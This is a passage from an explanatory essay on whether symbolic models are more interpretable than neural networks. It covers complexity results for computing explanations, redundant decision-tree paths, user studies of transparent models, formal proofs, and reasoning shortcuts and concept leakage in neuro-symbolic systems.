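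McDermott worried about exaggerated claims for what programs could do, whereas Wentworth worries about how much people know about a program's parts. Renaming the parts helps to test both concerns. If a claim about a program seems convincing only with the original names, the evidence for it is weak.

Even after the renaming, someone who sees only X1 to X5 can tell that X2 and X3 affect X5 only through X4, and can follow every step of the calculation. Wentworth's definition of interpretability leaves out this knowledge of how the parts produce the behaviour. One commenter on the essay imagined finding that a neural network was doing its reasoning with a huge Bayesian network. That would be great progress even if nobody could label the nodes, and anyone who builds a Bayesian network directly has that knowledge from the start. Another commenter replied that a neural network's wiring also restricts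 which parts can affect which.

### Five parts or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with the main point but thought Wentworth's title was too strong. A probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parts is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but nobody can understand either system if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Byrnes suggested that a more defensible title would say that systems of logic and probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

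Other participants thought the important difference was between models that people build by hand and models that learn from data. In most of the symbolic models that seem clear, a person decided what each part should mean before running the system. A neural network built this way can be just as clear. For example, the four-unit network that computed whether two pairs of objects were alike is easy to follow because its weights were chosen to match the steps of a simple program.

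In Wentworth's defence, a fair comparison has to be between learned models of equal ability. A five-node diagram can't translate a novel, so its clarity is weak evidence that a symbolic system able to do so would also be clear. One participant thought that refusing to learn a probabilistic model from data would eventually become a serious handicap. Another pointed out that if an algorithm produced an accurate Bayesian network with a billion nodes, nobody would have time to label them all.

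A participant who works on probabilistic programming replied with examples of useful, large symbolic models that they considered far more interpretable than neural networks. The examples included the Unity game engine, which models the physical world; Pixar's RenderMan, which models light; and GLEAMviz, which models the spread of epidemics. Each may be too complex for one person to understand completely, but people can understand it in sections.

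These examples are good evidence that size alone does not make a system opaque. But people wrote these programs, and each covers a limited subject. A learned model of the whole world might not be as readable, because it would include everything from the usual colour of tyres to the hunches of a great mathematician, and many of those hunches have no English names.

Language models have since made part of this problem easier. They can write programs, as Frieder's agents for the ARC-AGI puzzles do, and name every variable. But the names a model chooses need testing as much as those a programmer chooses.

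### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Some computer scientists have tried to compare kinds of model without relying on impressions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, count one kind of model as more interpretable than another if it takes less computation to answer questions about its decisions. One of their questions asks for the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the model's answer. In symbols, a set of features S is a sufficient reason for the answer M(x) if

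M(x′) = M(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on S

A textbook decision tree, which Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use as an example, provides a small case. It predicts whether someone will read a message in an online discussion:

- If the message is long, the person skips it.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, the person reads it.
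- If it is short and a follow-up, the person reads it if they know the author and skips it otherwise.

Suppose that a message is short, is a follow-up and has a known author. The tree predicts that the person will read it. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep some of these facts and look for a message that shares them but gets the opposite answer:

| Facts we keep | Message that the person would skip | Sufficient? |
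|---|---|---|
| Short | A short follow-up by an unknown author | No |
| Follow-up | A long follow-up | No |
| Known author | A long message by a known author | No |
| Short, follow-up | A short follow-up by an unknown author | No |
| Follow-up, known author | A long follow-up by a known author | No |
| Short, known author | None | Yes |

The smallest sufficient reason is that the message is short and has a known author. With three features, there are only eight sets to try, but with 30 there would be more than a billion. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees, so no known method is fast for every tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

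A single artificial neuron can make the same decisions. It gives a message 2 points for being short, 1 for starting a new thread and 1 for having a known author, and predicts that the person will read it if the total is at least 3. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we add facts, starting with those that contribute most, until they guarantee 3 points whatever the other facts are. "Short" guarantees only 2 points, but adding "known author" guarantees 3, so we get the same answer as before. This method works for any single neuron and is fast even with thousands of inputs.

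Barceló and colleagues considered four questions:

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single neuron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
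| If we fix these facts, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known fast method. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. For a tree, we can easily check whether a set of facts guarantees the answer by looking at every branch the facts leave open. For a network, even this check is hard, so finding the smallest such set is harder still.

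These results support the common belief that networks are the hardest of the three to explain, since networks come last or joint last on every question. Depth can also matter. Under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, and with limits on the precision of the weights, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

But the results do not show that symbols make a model easy to explain. The decision tree and the single neuron each do better on one question. The neuron has no rules or variables, only a short sum, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for the neuron than for the tree.

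#### Rules can be harder than trees

Later work further weakens the case for symbols. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) studied decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules with a default answer. Decision sets look even more readable than trees, but some explanations are harder to compute for them than for trees.

For example, suppose a bank refuses a loan if any rule in its list applies, and a refused applicant wants to know what to change. The new application has to avoid every rule at once, and a change that avoids one rule may trigger another. Deciding whether any application could avoid them all is NP-complete, even though each rule is clear on its own. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that finding a set of changes that includes no unnecessary ones is hard for decision sets like the bank's but fast for a single decision tree.

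Combining models adds to the difficulty. Practical systems often take a vote among many decision trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that, for any fixed number of trees, a reasonably fast method can find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, but the time needed can rise steeply as the number of trees grows. The results for groups of linear models are worse.

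The difficulty of computing an explanation also depends on its type. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that for a single tree, it is easy to find a set of facts that guarantees the answer, with none superfluous, but NP-hard if the facts only have to make the answer probable. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers how much an input could change without affecting the decision, as when a bank tells an applicant that it would have refused the loan even if their salary were higher. These explanations are again harder to compute for networks than for single neurons or trees.

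All these theorems concern the worst case, so ordinary examples may be much easier. They also measure difficulty relative to a model's size, which can make trees look easier to analyze than they are. Suppose a model has to determine whether the number of "yes" answers on a form with 20 questions is odd. A network can do this with 20 hidden units. A decision tree has to check all 20 answers on every branch, because any answer could change the result, so it needs 2²⁰ branches, more than a million. A method that is fast relative to the size of that tree may still take a long time.

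A computer can find an explanation that nobody understands, such as a one-pixel change that fools an image classifier. Barceló and colleagues' theorems are about how much work a computer must do to find an explanation, not whether the explanation makes sense to a person. They do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, because most definitions refer to human understanding.

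### Conditions that do no work

People usually explain a decision tree's answer by listing the conditions along the path that led to it. For the message in the example, the path is "short, follow-up, known author". The smallest sufficient reason leaves out "follow-up", because the person would also read a short message by a known author that started a new thread. The path accurately records what the program checked, but it gives the false impression that all three facts mattered.

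Izza and colleagues found such redundant conditions in most of the textbook and survey examples they examined. In published trees from methods designed to make trees as small and simple as possible, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant conditions. One tree, for noughts and crosses, has a path with five conditions about which squares contain an X, but an X in the top right and an X in the bottom right are enough to guarantee the tree's answer. In trees for more complex data, some paths had over seven times as many redundant features as necessary ones.

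Better training can't always prevent this. Suppose an alarm should sound if at least one of 50 sensors is on. A decision tree has to check the sensors one at a time. If only the last sensor is on, the path has 50 conditions ("sensor 1 is off", "sensor 2 is off" and so on), although the last condition, "sensor 50 is on", is sufficient by itself. Izza and colleagues proved that every tree that computes this kind of function correctly has such a path.

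Izza and colleagues give fast methods for removing redundant conditions from a path through a decision tree until every remaining condition is needed. In their tests, this took a fraction of a second per tree. The result may not be the smallest sufficient reason, but it is often much shorter than the path. Trees therefore have an advantage over networks, for which even checking that a reason is sufficient is hard. But this advantage comes from how easily a program can analyse a tree, so people who only read the tree do not get the full benefit.

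### Following the steps and understanding the parts

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

A model can be simulatable but not decomposable, like the sprinkler diagram with random strings for names. The reverse is true of a list of 10,000 rules like the one for zebras. Simulatability is harder to judge for decision trees, because a very large tree can still have short paths. Someone might easily follow one decision without knowing what the tree does in general.

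Because both properties depend on size and on the choice of inputs, Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Parts of a model that are easy to read can also be misinterpreted. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, since people at high risk may be more likely to get vaccinated. The label "vaccination" is correct in both cases, but someone who read the weight as the effect of the vaccine could be badly wrong.

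#### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether clear models help people. They asked members of the public to predict the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, a simple explicit semantic model that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

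The model used either two features or eight, and only some people saw its weights along with its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, except that the two-feature and eight-feature models disagreed about one unusual apartment. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow the predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point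 scale.

The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model err. The model valued it far too highly because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who saw a black box, even though the cause of the error was on their screen.

The researchers ran three more experiments to find out why. The sizes of the effects in this table are approximate conversions from the reported test statistics, in standard deviations:

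| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | 0.2 less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | 0.3 less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | 0.4 less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

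The most likely explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Warning people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual removed most of the harm, and having them make an estimate before seeing the model may have done the same. The clear model with eight features, which gave people the most to read, also led to the worst results on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

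The effects on error correction are fairly small, and they come from one kind of model and from people with no special training. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that transparency helped them, though not their participants. They designed a test case where the model would fail by looking at its weights and noticing that it would overvalue bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. People using a transparent model to make a decision may be worse at noticing its errors, even though people who have time to study it can predict where it will fail.

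### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof in Lean is about as symbolic as anything people make. If symbols and stated rules were enough for understanding, such proofs should be the easiest to understand.

One of the largest proofs is about the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem that lists them is short, but mathematicians call it the Enormous Theorem because its proof is so long. According to Scientific American, the proof fills about 15,000 pages, or perhaps closer to 10,000, across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Four mathematicians published a 350-page overview of it.

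In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought it would be "hopeless" to ask people to translate the proof into Lean because of its length, and proposed the task as a standard challenge for AI. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that it had translated the proof. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

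Experts had read those articles and understood the ideas, but had missed the errors. A formal proof adds certainty that the theorem follows from the definitions, and it can be checked by a program that has no understanding of what a group is. That certainty is different from knowing why the theorem is true.

Such a proof is so long that, as with a network's weights, full access to it does not bring understanding. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof at one line per second, without a break, would take 197 days, and by the end the reader would probably remember little of the beginning.

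Still, a formal proof is easier to study than a list of weights. It breaks down into lemmas, which are smaller results with exact statements. A mathematician can read a lemma's statement, trust the checker to have verified it, and ignore the thousands of lines behind it. If the lemmas correspond to ideas that mathematicians find natural, their statements could serve as an outline of the argument. Researchers have to work out a neuron's function by experiment, because it comes with no such statement. But Lean's rules don't require a program to choose natural lemmas, and a proof split into thousands of arbitrary pieces would pass the same checks.

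Wentworth's point about labels applies here. The name "SimpleGroup" is just a string of characters to the checker. If the definition were wrong, Lean would verify a theorem about a different kind of object under a misleading name. So people still have to read the definitions and the final statement and judge whether they mean what mathematicians intend. This is the only part the checker can't do for them, and it is far less work than reading the proof.

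Researchers have begun to treat correctness and understanding as separate requirements. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference lets authors use AI, but requires each submission to come with a video in which one of them explains the work.

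## Does giving a network named concepts fix what those concepts mean?

Naming a network's concepts does not fix what they mean, even if the system that uses them gives the right answers. This matters for hybrid systems, in which a neural network turns raw data such as pictures into concepts like "red light", and explicit rules derive the answer from those concepts. The designers choose the names, so Wentworth's warning about labels applies here too, even though readable rules make the system look much less opaque than an ordinary network.

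### A game player in two halves

Garnelo and colleagues built an early hybrid for a simple video game. The player moves a plus sign around the screen, gaining a point for each cross it touches and losing a point for each circle. In some versions of the game the objects always form the same grid, and in others their positions are random. The system works in three stages:

1. A small neural network, trained to reproduce 5,000 pictures of the game's objects, picks out the spots where its activations are strongest. The program treats each spot as an object and gives two objects the same type if their activations are similar enough.
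2. The program tracks objects from frame to frame, on the assumption that an object probably stays close to its last position, keeps its type and has about as many neighbours as before. It then records how nearby objects move relative to one another.
3. For each pair of types, such as plus sign and cross, the program learns a table of how good each move is at each relative position. To choose a move, it adds up the values for all nearby objects and takes the move with the highest total.

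If the plus sign moves up towards a cross, anyone can look in the table and see that "up" has a high value there. Garnelo and colleagues compared the hybrid with DQN, a neural network that learns its moves directly from the pixels. They measured what share of the objects each system collected were crosses, where chance is about 50%:

| Layout of the objects | Hybrid | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | About 70% | 100% |
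| Random | About 70% | About 50% |
| Fixed grid in training, random in the test | About 70% | About 50% |

DQN did better on the fixed grid because it learned to move diagonally down the screen, a route that met only crosses. With random layouts, it still played at chance level after 1,000 rounds of training, whereas the hybrid played well after 200. This supports the claim that symbols help a system generalize, but the comparison was uneven because the hybrid started with assumptions that DQN lacked, such as that objects persist and that only nearby ones matter. The hybrid's network had also already seen the 5,000 pictures.

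The hybrid had only numbered types, with no concept such as "cross" supplied in advance. People could name the types by looking at the screen, and the names fitted because the game has three distinct shapes on a plain background. In photographs of traffic, groups of similar-looking patches may not match any concept that people have a word for, so designers usually choose the concepts in advance.

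### Bottlenecks and extracted rules

To build a concept bottleneck model, people choose a list of concepts and label the training pictures with them. The network learns to predict these concepts, and a simple final step, usually a weighted sum, turns its predictions into an answer. A model for recognizing zebras would first estimate "stripes" and "horse" and then calculate "zebra" from those numbers. If the model misses the stripes, a user can correct that value and see whether the answer changes.

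d'Avila Garcez prefers to train a network first and extract the rules afterwards, for example by using the network's answers to build a decision tree. The standard measure of success is fidelity, which is how closely the extracted rules match the network. If a rule gives the same answer as the zebra network for 930 out of 1,000 pictures, we could put its fidelity at 93%. The rule should copy the network's mistakes too, because the aim is to describe the network and not the animals.

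With such a rule, an expert can ask what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. But even a rule that matches the network's behavior closely shows little about what its terms mean. An extracted rule A → B means that when one group of neurons is active, so is another, and someone still has to find out what the two groups respond to. Extraction is also hard to scale up. d'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck of the approach and describes extracting knowledge from large language models as daunting, "if not impossible". The proposed alternative is to extract rules from small parts of a network while it is still learning, let experts question and revise them, and then continue training.

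### Right answers from wrong concepts

Labelling concepts is expensive, so designers of hybrids with fixed rules often train them on the final answers alone. They hope that a network can satisfy the rules only by learning the intended concepts. A reasoning shortcut is a relabelling of the concepts that defeats this hope because it leaves every training answer unchanged:

rules(α(g)) = rules(g) for every g in the training data

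Here g is the true combination of concepts in an example, and α(g) is the combination that the network reports.

The smallest case has two bits, each 0 or 1, and a rule called exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that the network reads one bit at a time, in the same way for both. It then has four possible ways of reading:

| 0 read as | 1 read as | Answer for 0, 0 | Answer for 0, 1 | Answer for 1, 0 | Answer for 1, 1 | Fits the training answers? |
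|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Two of the four readings fit, and one of them gets every bit wrong. More data cannot help, because the table already covers every possible input. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), an overview of research on shortcuts, shows that the problem grows if the network reads both bits together. It could then report any of four pairs for each of the four true pairs, giving 4⁴ = 256 possible readings. Sixteen fit, because the network can report either equal pair when the bits are the same and either unequal pair when they differ.

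The overview gives a similar example with handwritten digits. The network is given pictures of a 4 and a 5 labelled only with their sum, 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 labelled only with their sum, 5. It can satisfy both sums by reading the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the sum is also a picture of a digit. The network only has to make its readings of the first two pictures add up to its reading of the third, so it can read every picture as 0.

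#### Pedestrians and red lights

This also matters outside arithmetic, for example in a driving system whose rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. DeepProbLog, a system for combining networks with logical rules, adds up the probabilities of every combination that leads to stopping. If the two concepts are independent, the total is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

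Training adjusts the network to make the right action more probable. When a picture shows only a pedestrian, raising the probability of "red light" does this just as well as raising the probability of "pedestrian". The system can therefore learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time it should.

The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance could then drive at pedestrians while following its rules exactly. In the original car, the explanation is still false, because it gives a red light as the reason for the decision when the picture contains only a person. Even a formal proof that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" concept is active would not guarantee that it stops for pedestrians.

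Marconato and colleagues relate this to Harnad's distinction between discrimination and identification. The system discriminates well enough for its task, because it separates scenes that require stopping from those that do not, but it fails to identify what is in them. They add that shortcuts are harmless if people want only accurate answers that obey the rules.

### How often shortcuts occur

A shortcut that is possible in principle might still be rare in practice. To find out, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three kinds of hybrid until they had 30 models of each kind that fitted the training answers almost perfectly. The training data included every combination of concepts. This table gives the share of models that had learned a shortcut:

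| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

Semantic Loss penalizes a network during training for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. When the researchers made the models read each bit or digit separately, all six figures fell to zero.

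Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data had gaps. In another test, the models were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even digits or two odd ones. Since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12, a model can misclassify even digits as odd ones and still get such sums right. The models scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits.

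Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, compared hybrids with other networks on three tasks. One was the digit task with gaps, one asked whether pictures of coloured shapes fitted a logical pattern, and one used computer-generated traffic scenes. Each cell gives the score for answers and then the score for concepts, where 1 is perfect:

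| Model | Digits | Shapes | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.87, 0.25 | 0.80, 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66, 0.05 | 0.77, 0.35 | 0.82, 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.36, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57, 0.07 | 0.72, 0.33 | 0.93, 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62, 0.04 | 0.99, 0.32 | 0.90, 0.43 |

CLIP is a model pretrained on pictures and their captions. The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts on every task, but it was the only one given any concept labels, and its answers were the worst on two of the three tasks. The last two models have no named concepts, so the researchers had to extract concepts from them with a probing tool. This can add noise, which makes their concept scores less certain.

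They also tested the traffic models with the ambulance rule. DeepProbLog's score for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72. The ordinary network's score fell much further, from 0.93 to 0.47, but the score of the network that used CLIP fell only to 0.81. Having explicit rules therefore did not guarantee the best performance when the rules changed.

These figures do not measure how common shortcuts are in working products, because the researchers chose tasks in which shortcuts were possible. The 2026 overview says that their frequency in real applications is hard to gauge. But the 2023 study found a similar gap in real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog scored 71 out of 100 for choosing actions and 39 for recognizing the 21 concepts behind them.

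### When the answers determine the concepts

Sometimes the right answers force a network to learn the intended concepts, most clearly when a rule gives a different answer for every combination of concepts. With two bits a and b, the rule 2a + b gives 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each answer determines both bits. The rule "a or b" gives 1 for three different combinations, so a network can confuse them and still answer correctly. Few practical rules determine the concepts as fully as 2a + b. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in the driving task have about two million combinations, many of them impossible on a real road, while its four yes-or-no actions have only 16.

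A less informative rule can be enough to fix what the concepts mean if the same network reads each item separately. In full digit addition, the examples include pairs such as 7 + 7 = 14, which leave only one way to read a 7. Exclusive-or on two bits has no such examples, because two 0s and two 1s give the same answer. A network could therefore read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 and still answer correctly. This swap fails with three bits, because reversing all three also reverses the answer.

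The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a theorem by Wang and colleagues that extends this idea to models that make some mistakes. If a repeated item always gives an answer that no other repeated item gives, a small enough error rate for answers guarantees a small error rate for concepts. The guarantee weakens as the number of items grows. With two items, the error rate for concepts can be as large as a multiple of the square root of the error rate for answers, so a model with one wrong answer in 10,000 might have one wrong concept in 100.

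Another theorem covers rules in general. If no relabelling of the concepts fits the training answers, any model that fits them perfectly has the intended concepts, even if the model is able to spread its probability over several readings. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pictures that clearly show their concepts, and concepts that determine the answer. It also assumes that a system cannot become more certain of an answer by mixing readings that lead to different answers. DeepProbLog meets this last condition.

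Designers can look for shortcuts before training. A program by Bortolotti and colleagues translates the task into a logical formula and counts the readings of the concepts that fit the training data. When the data cover every case, it finds 6 readings for a rule that requires all three bits to be 1, and 24 for the exclusive-or of three bits. With only one training example, the count for exclusive-or rises to 192. Designers can use the program only if they know which combinations of concepts occur in their data.

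#### When the rule is learned too

A system that learns its rules as well as its concepts can get both wrong together. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) uses the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. A network can solve it by classifying every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, which loses most of the information about the digits but keeps the right rule.

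The 2026 overview adds a case in which the rule is also wrong. Suppose the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, and the system learns to subtract the second reading from the first. It gets 0, 0 and 1, which are all correct. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a possible answer. Labels for the concepts do not always prevent this, since a system can learn the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule.

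### Concepts that carry extra information

A correct concept can also mislead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines *concept leakage* as the passing of information about the answer through a bottleneck model's concept layer when the concept labels do not contain that information.

Suppose a model has to tell zebras from tigers, in equal numbers, and its only concept is "stripes". Both animals have stripes, so the concept alone should allow no more than 50% accuracy. But the network outputs a number for "stripes", and training might lead it to output 0.95 for zebras and 0.85 for tigers. Both numbers round to 1, so the concept is always correct when rounded, while the final step uses the difference between them to name every animal correctly.

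*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible use of the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy with true concepts, 0)

In the example, this is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points. Leakage also spoils users' corrections. If a user changes a tiger's 0.85 to 1 because the animal clearly has stripes, the model will probably classify it as a zebra.

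Rounding the concepts before the final step would prevent this leakage, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, but in the example it would reduce accuracy to 50%. Designers therefore have a reason to tolerate leakage when their list of concepts is too short for the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that making a model rely on the bottleneck alone can substantially reduce its performance.

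Low leakage scores also need careful interpretation, because concepts that carry no extra information still may not explain the answer. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero only because it predicted the answer from the picture and not from its concepts.

### What the remedies cost

#### Labels for concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the 2023 study of real driving scenes, labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61, while its action score fell from 71 to 68. The labels did not help with left turns, because annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent from many pictures that contained them.

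Ruling out every shortcut could require labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. One method that needs fewer labels compares each new picture with a few labelled examples of every concept, but it works only if pictures of the same concept form clear groups inside the network. Requiring labels also makes hybrids less appealing because, as Marra and colleagues point out, supporters advertise that hybrids can learn without labels for every concept.

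#### More tasks

Training one network on several tasks leaves fewer interpretations of its concepts that fit every task. For a small set of digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found concept scores of 0 out of 100 after training on sums, between 38 and 78 after training on products, and between 98 and 100 after training on both.

The tasks have to complement each other. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, adding a multiplication task rules out reading 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 × 6 is 18 and not 20. A network that reads the 4 as 5 and the 5 as 4 still gets 9 and 20, so the 2026 overview is wrong to say that only the intended reading then remains. Ruling out this swap would take something more, such as a question about which digit is larger or another pair containing one of the same digits. Each extra task also needs its own labelled answers, and researchers have no general method for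 designing tasks that remove every shortcut.

Designers can require the network to reconstruct the picture from its concepts. A network that labeled every digit 0 would fail, because the label would not specify which digit to draw. But a network that consistently swapped the labels of two digits would pass. Reconstructing a street scene is also much harder than reconstructing a digit.

#### Help from users

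Users can correct concepts one at a time if they know which ones to check. Hybrids usually assign high probabilities even to concepts they have learned wrongly, so these probabilities are a poor guide to which concepts need checking. BEARS trains 5 to 10 networks together and encourages them to interpret the concepts differently while still fitting the answers. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, while all of them agree on green lights. Their disagreement shows users where labels would help most. The method takes more computing and doesn't remove any shortcuts by itself, but it can reduce the number of labels people have to supply.

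#### Names from pretrained models

Designers can also avoid manual labels by asking a pretrained model to name and detect the concepts. But such models sometimes fail to recognize basic visual concepts, and a network that uses them can inherit their mistakes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tested one such system by shuffling the information about its concepts. If the system had relied on what the concepts meant, its accuracy should have dropped to chance. It stayed higher because the final step could use information about the answer contained in the exact strength of each concept.

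*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to supply only a rough starting point for concepts in Atari games. The right meaning of "left of" varies between these games. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder matters only when the player is on the same platform, whereas in *Skiing* the player's position matters relative to the midpoint between two flags. The system starts from the language model's general concept of "left" and adjusts it to raise the game score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. A strong penalty limits the score, while a weak one lets the concept become meaningless. In simplified versions of three games, the system matched or beat agents with handmade concepts.

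### Readable down to the symbols

In November 2026, Marra and colleagues argued that hybrids are typically "interpretable by design" if the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules, and the symbolic reasoning is not too complex. Shortcuts and leakage break the first condition, and a very long list of rules or an enormous proof would break the second. When both conditions hold, people can trace each answer back to the symbols that produced it and correct a symbol that is wrong.

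The trace goes back only as far as the symbols. It can show that the car stopped because the network output "red light", which is faithful to the rules, but it cannot show how the network got that symbol from the pixels. For that, Marra and colleagues recommend studying the network itself, for example by identifying the circuits that compute each symbol.

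## What gives a network's internal states their meaning?

Researchers can study a network's circuits to find out when an internal feature becomes active and how it affects the output. Suppose they do this for a network that handles text and pictures, and label one feature "tree". The feature might actually mean "tree", or the label might just be a convenient way for people to interpret it. Philosophers have long asked the same kind of question about brains, and their theories can imply different answers for the same feature.

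### When a feature is wrong about a tree

The simplest proposal is that a feature means "tree" because it is reliably active when a tree is present, but most correlations have nothing to do with meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the standard example of smoke, which carries information about fire because fires cause it. Smoke over a forest doesn't represent anything, though, if nobody is there to interpret it.

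A feature's activity can also correlate with too many labels. If every tree in the test pictures stands under an open sky, "outdoors" may fit the feature as well as "tree" does. More varied pictures would help separate these labels, but they would not solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose the feature is also active for telegraph poles in fog. We would like to call this a mistake, but the feature's activity matches "tree or telegraph pole in fog" better than it matches "tree", and under the longer label the feature is never wrong. A representation has to be capable of error, and a theory based on correlation alone does not allow for it.

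Many philosophers add that the system must use the information, which excludes features that correlate with trees but affect nothing. Researchers can test for use with causal interventions. If they switch the feature on and the network counts one more tree in the picture, the network probably uses the feature to count trees. However, the network uses the feature in the same way when the picture shows a pole in fog, so use doesn't settle whether the feature's response to the pole is an error.

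A third requirement, which does allow for error, is that the feature must have a function. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but natural selection kept them because they pumped, so a heart is faulty if it doesn't pump but not if it is quiet. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent the scene if they respond where there is no edge. Learning can also create functions. If training strengthened the tree feature because it carried information about trees, its response to the pole is a mistake. Such mistakes can even be common. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is much less harmful than missing a real predator.

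Theories of this kind, called teleosemantic theories, make meaning depend on history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as the trained network. The two networks would behave identically and respond in the same way to every intervention. But nothing selected the random network's states, so on a strict teleosemantic theory they would have no functions and would mean nothing. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the theory. If the theory is right, no experiment on the finished network can fully establish what its features mean.

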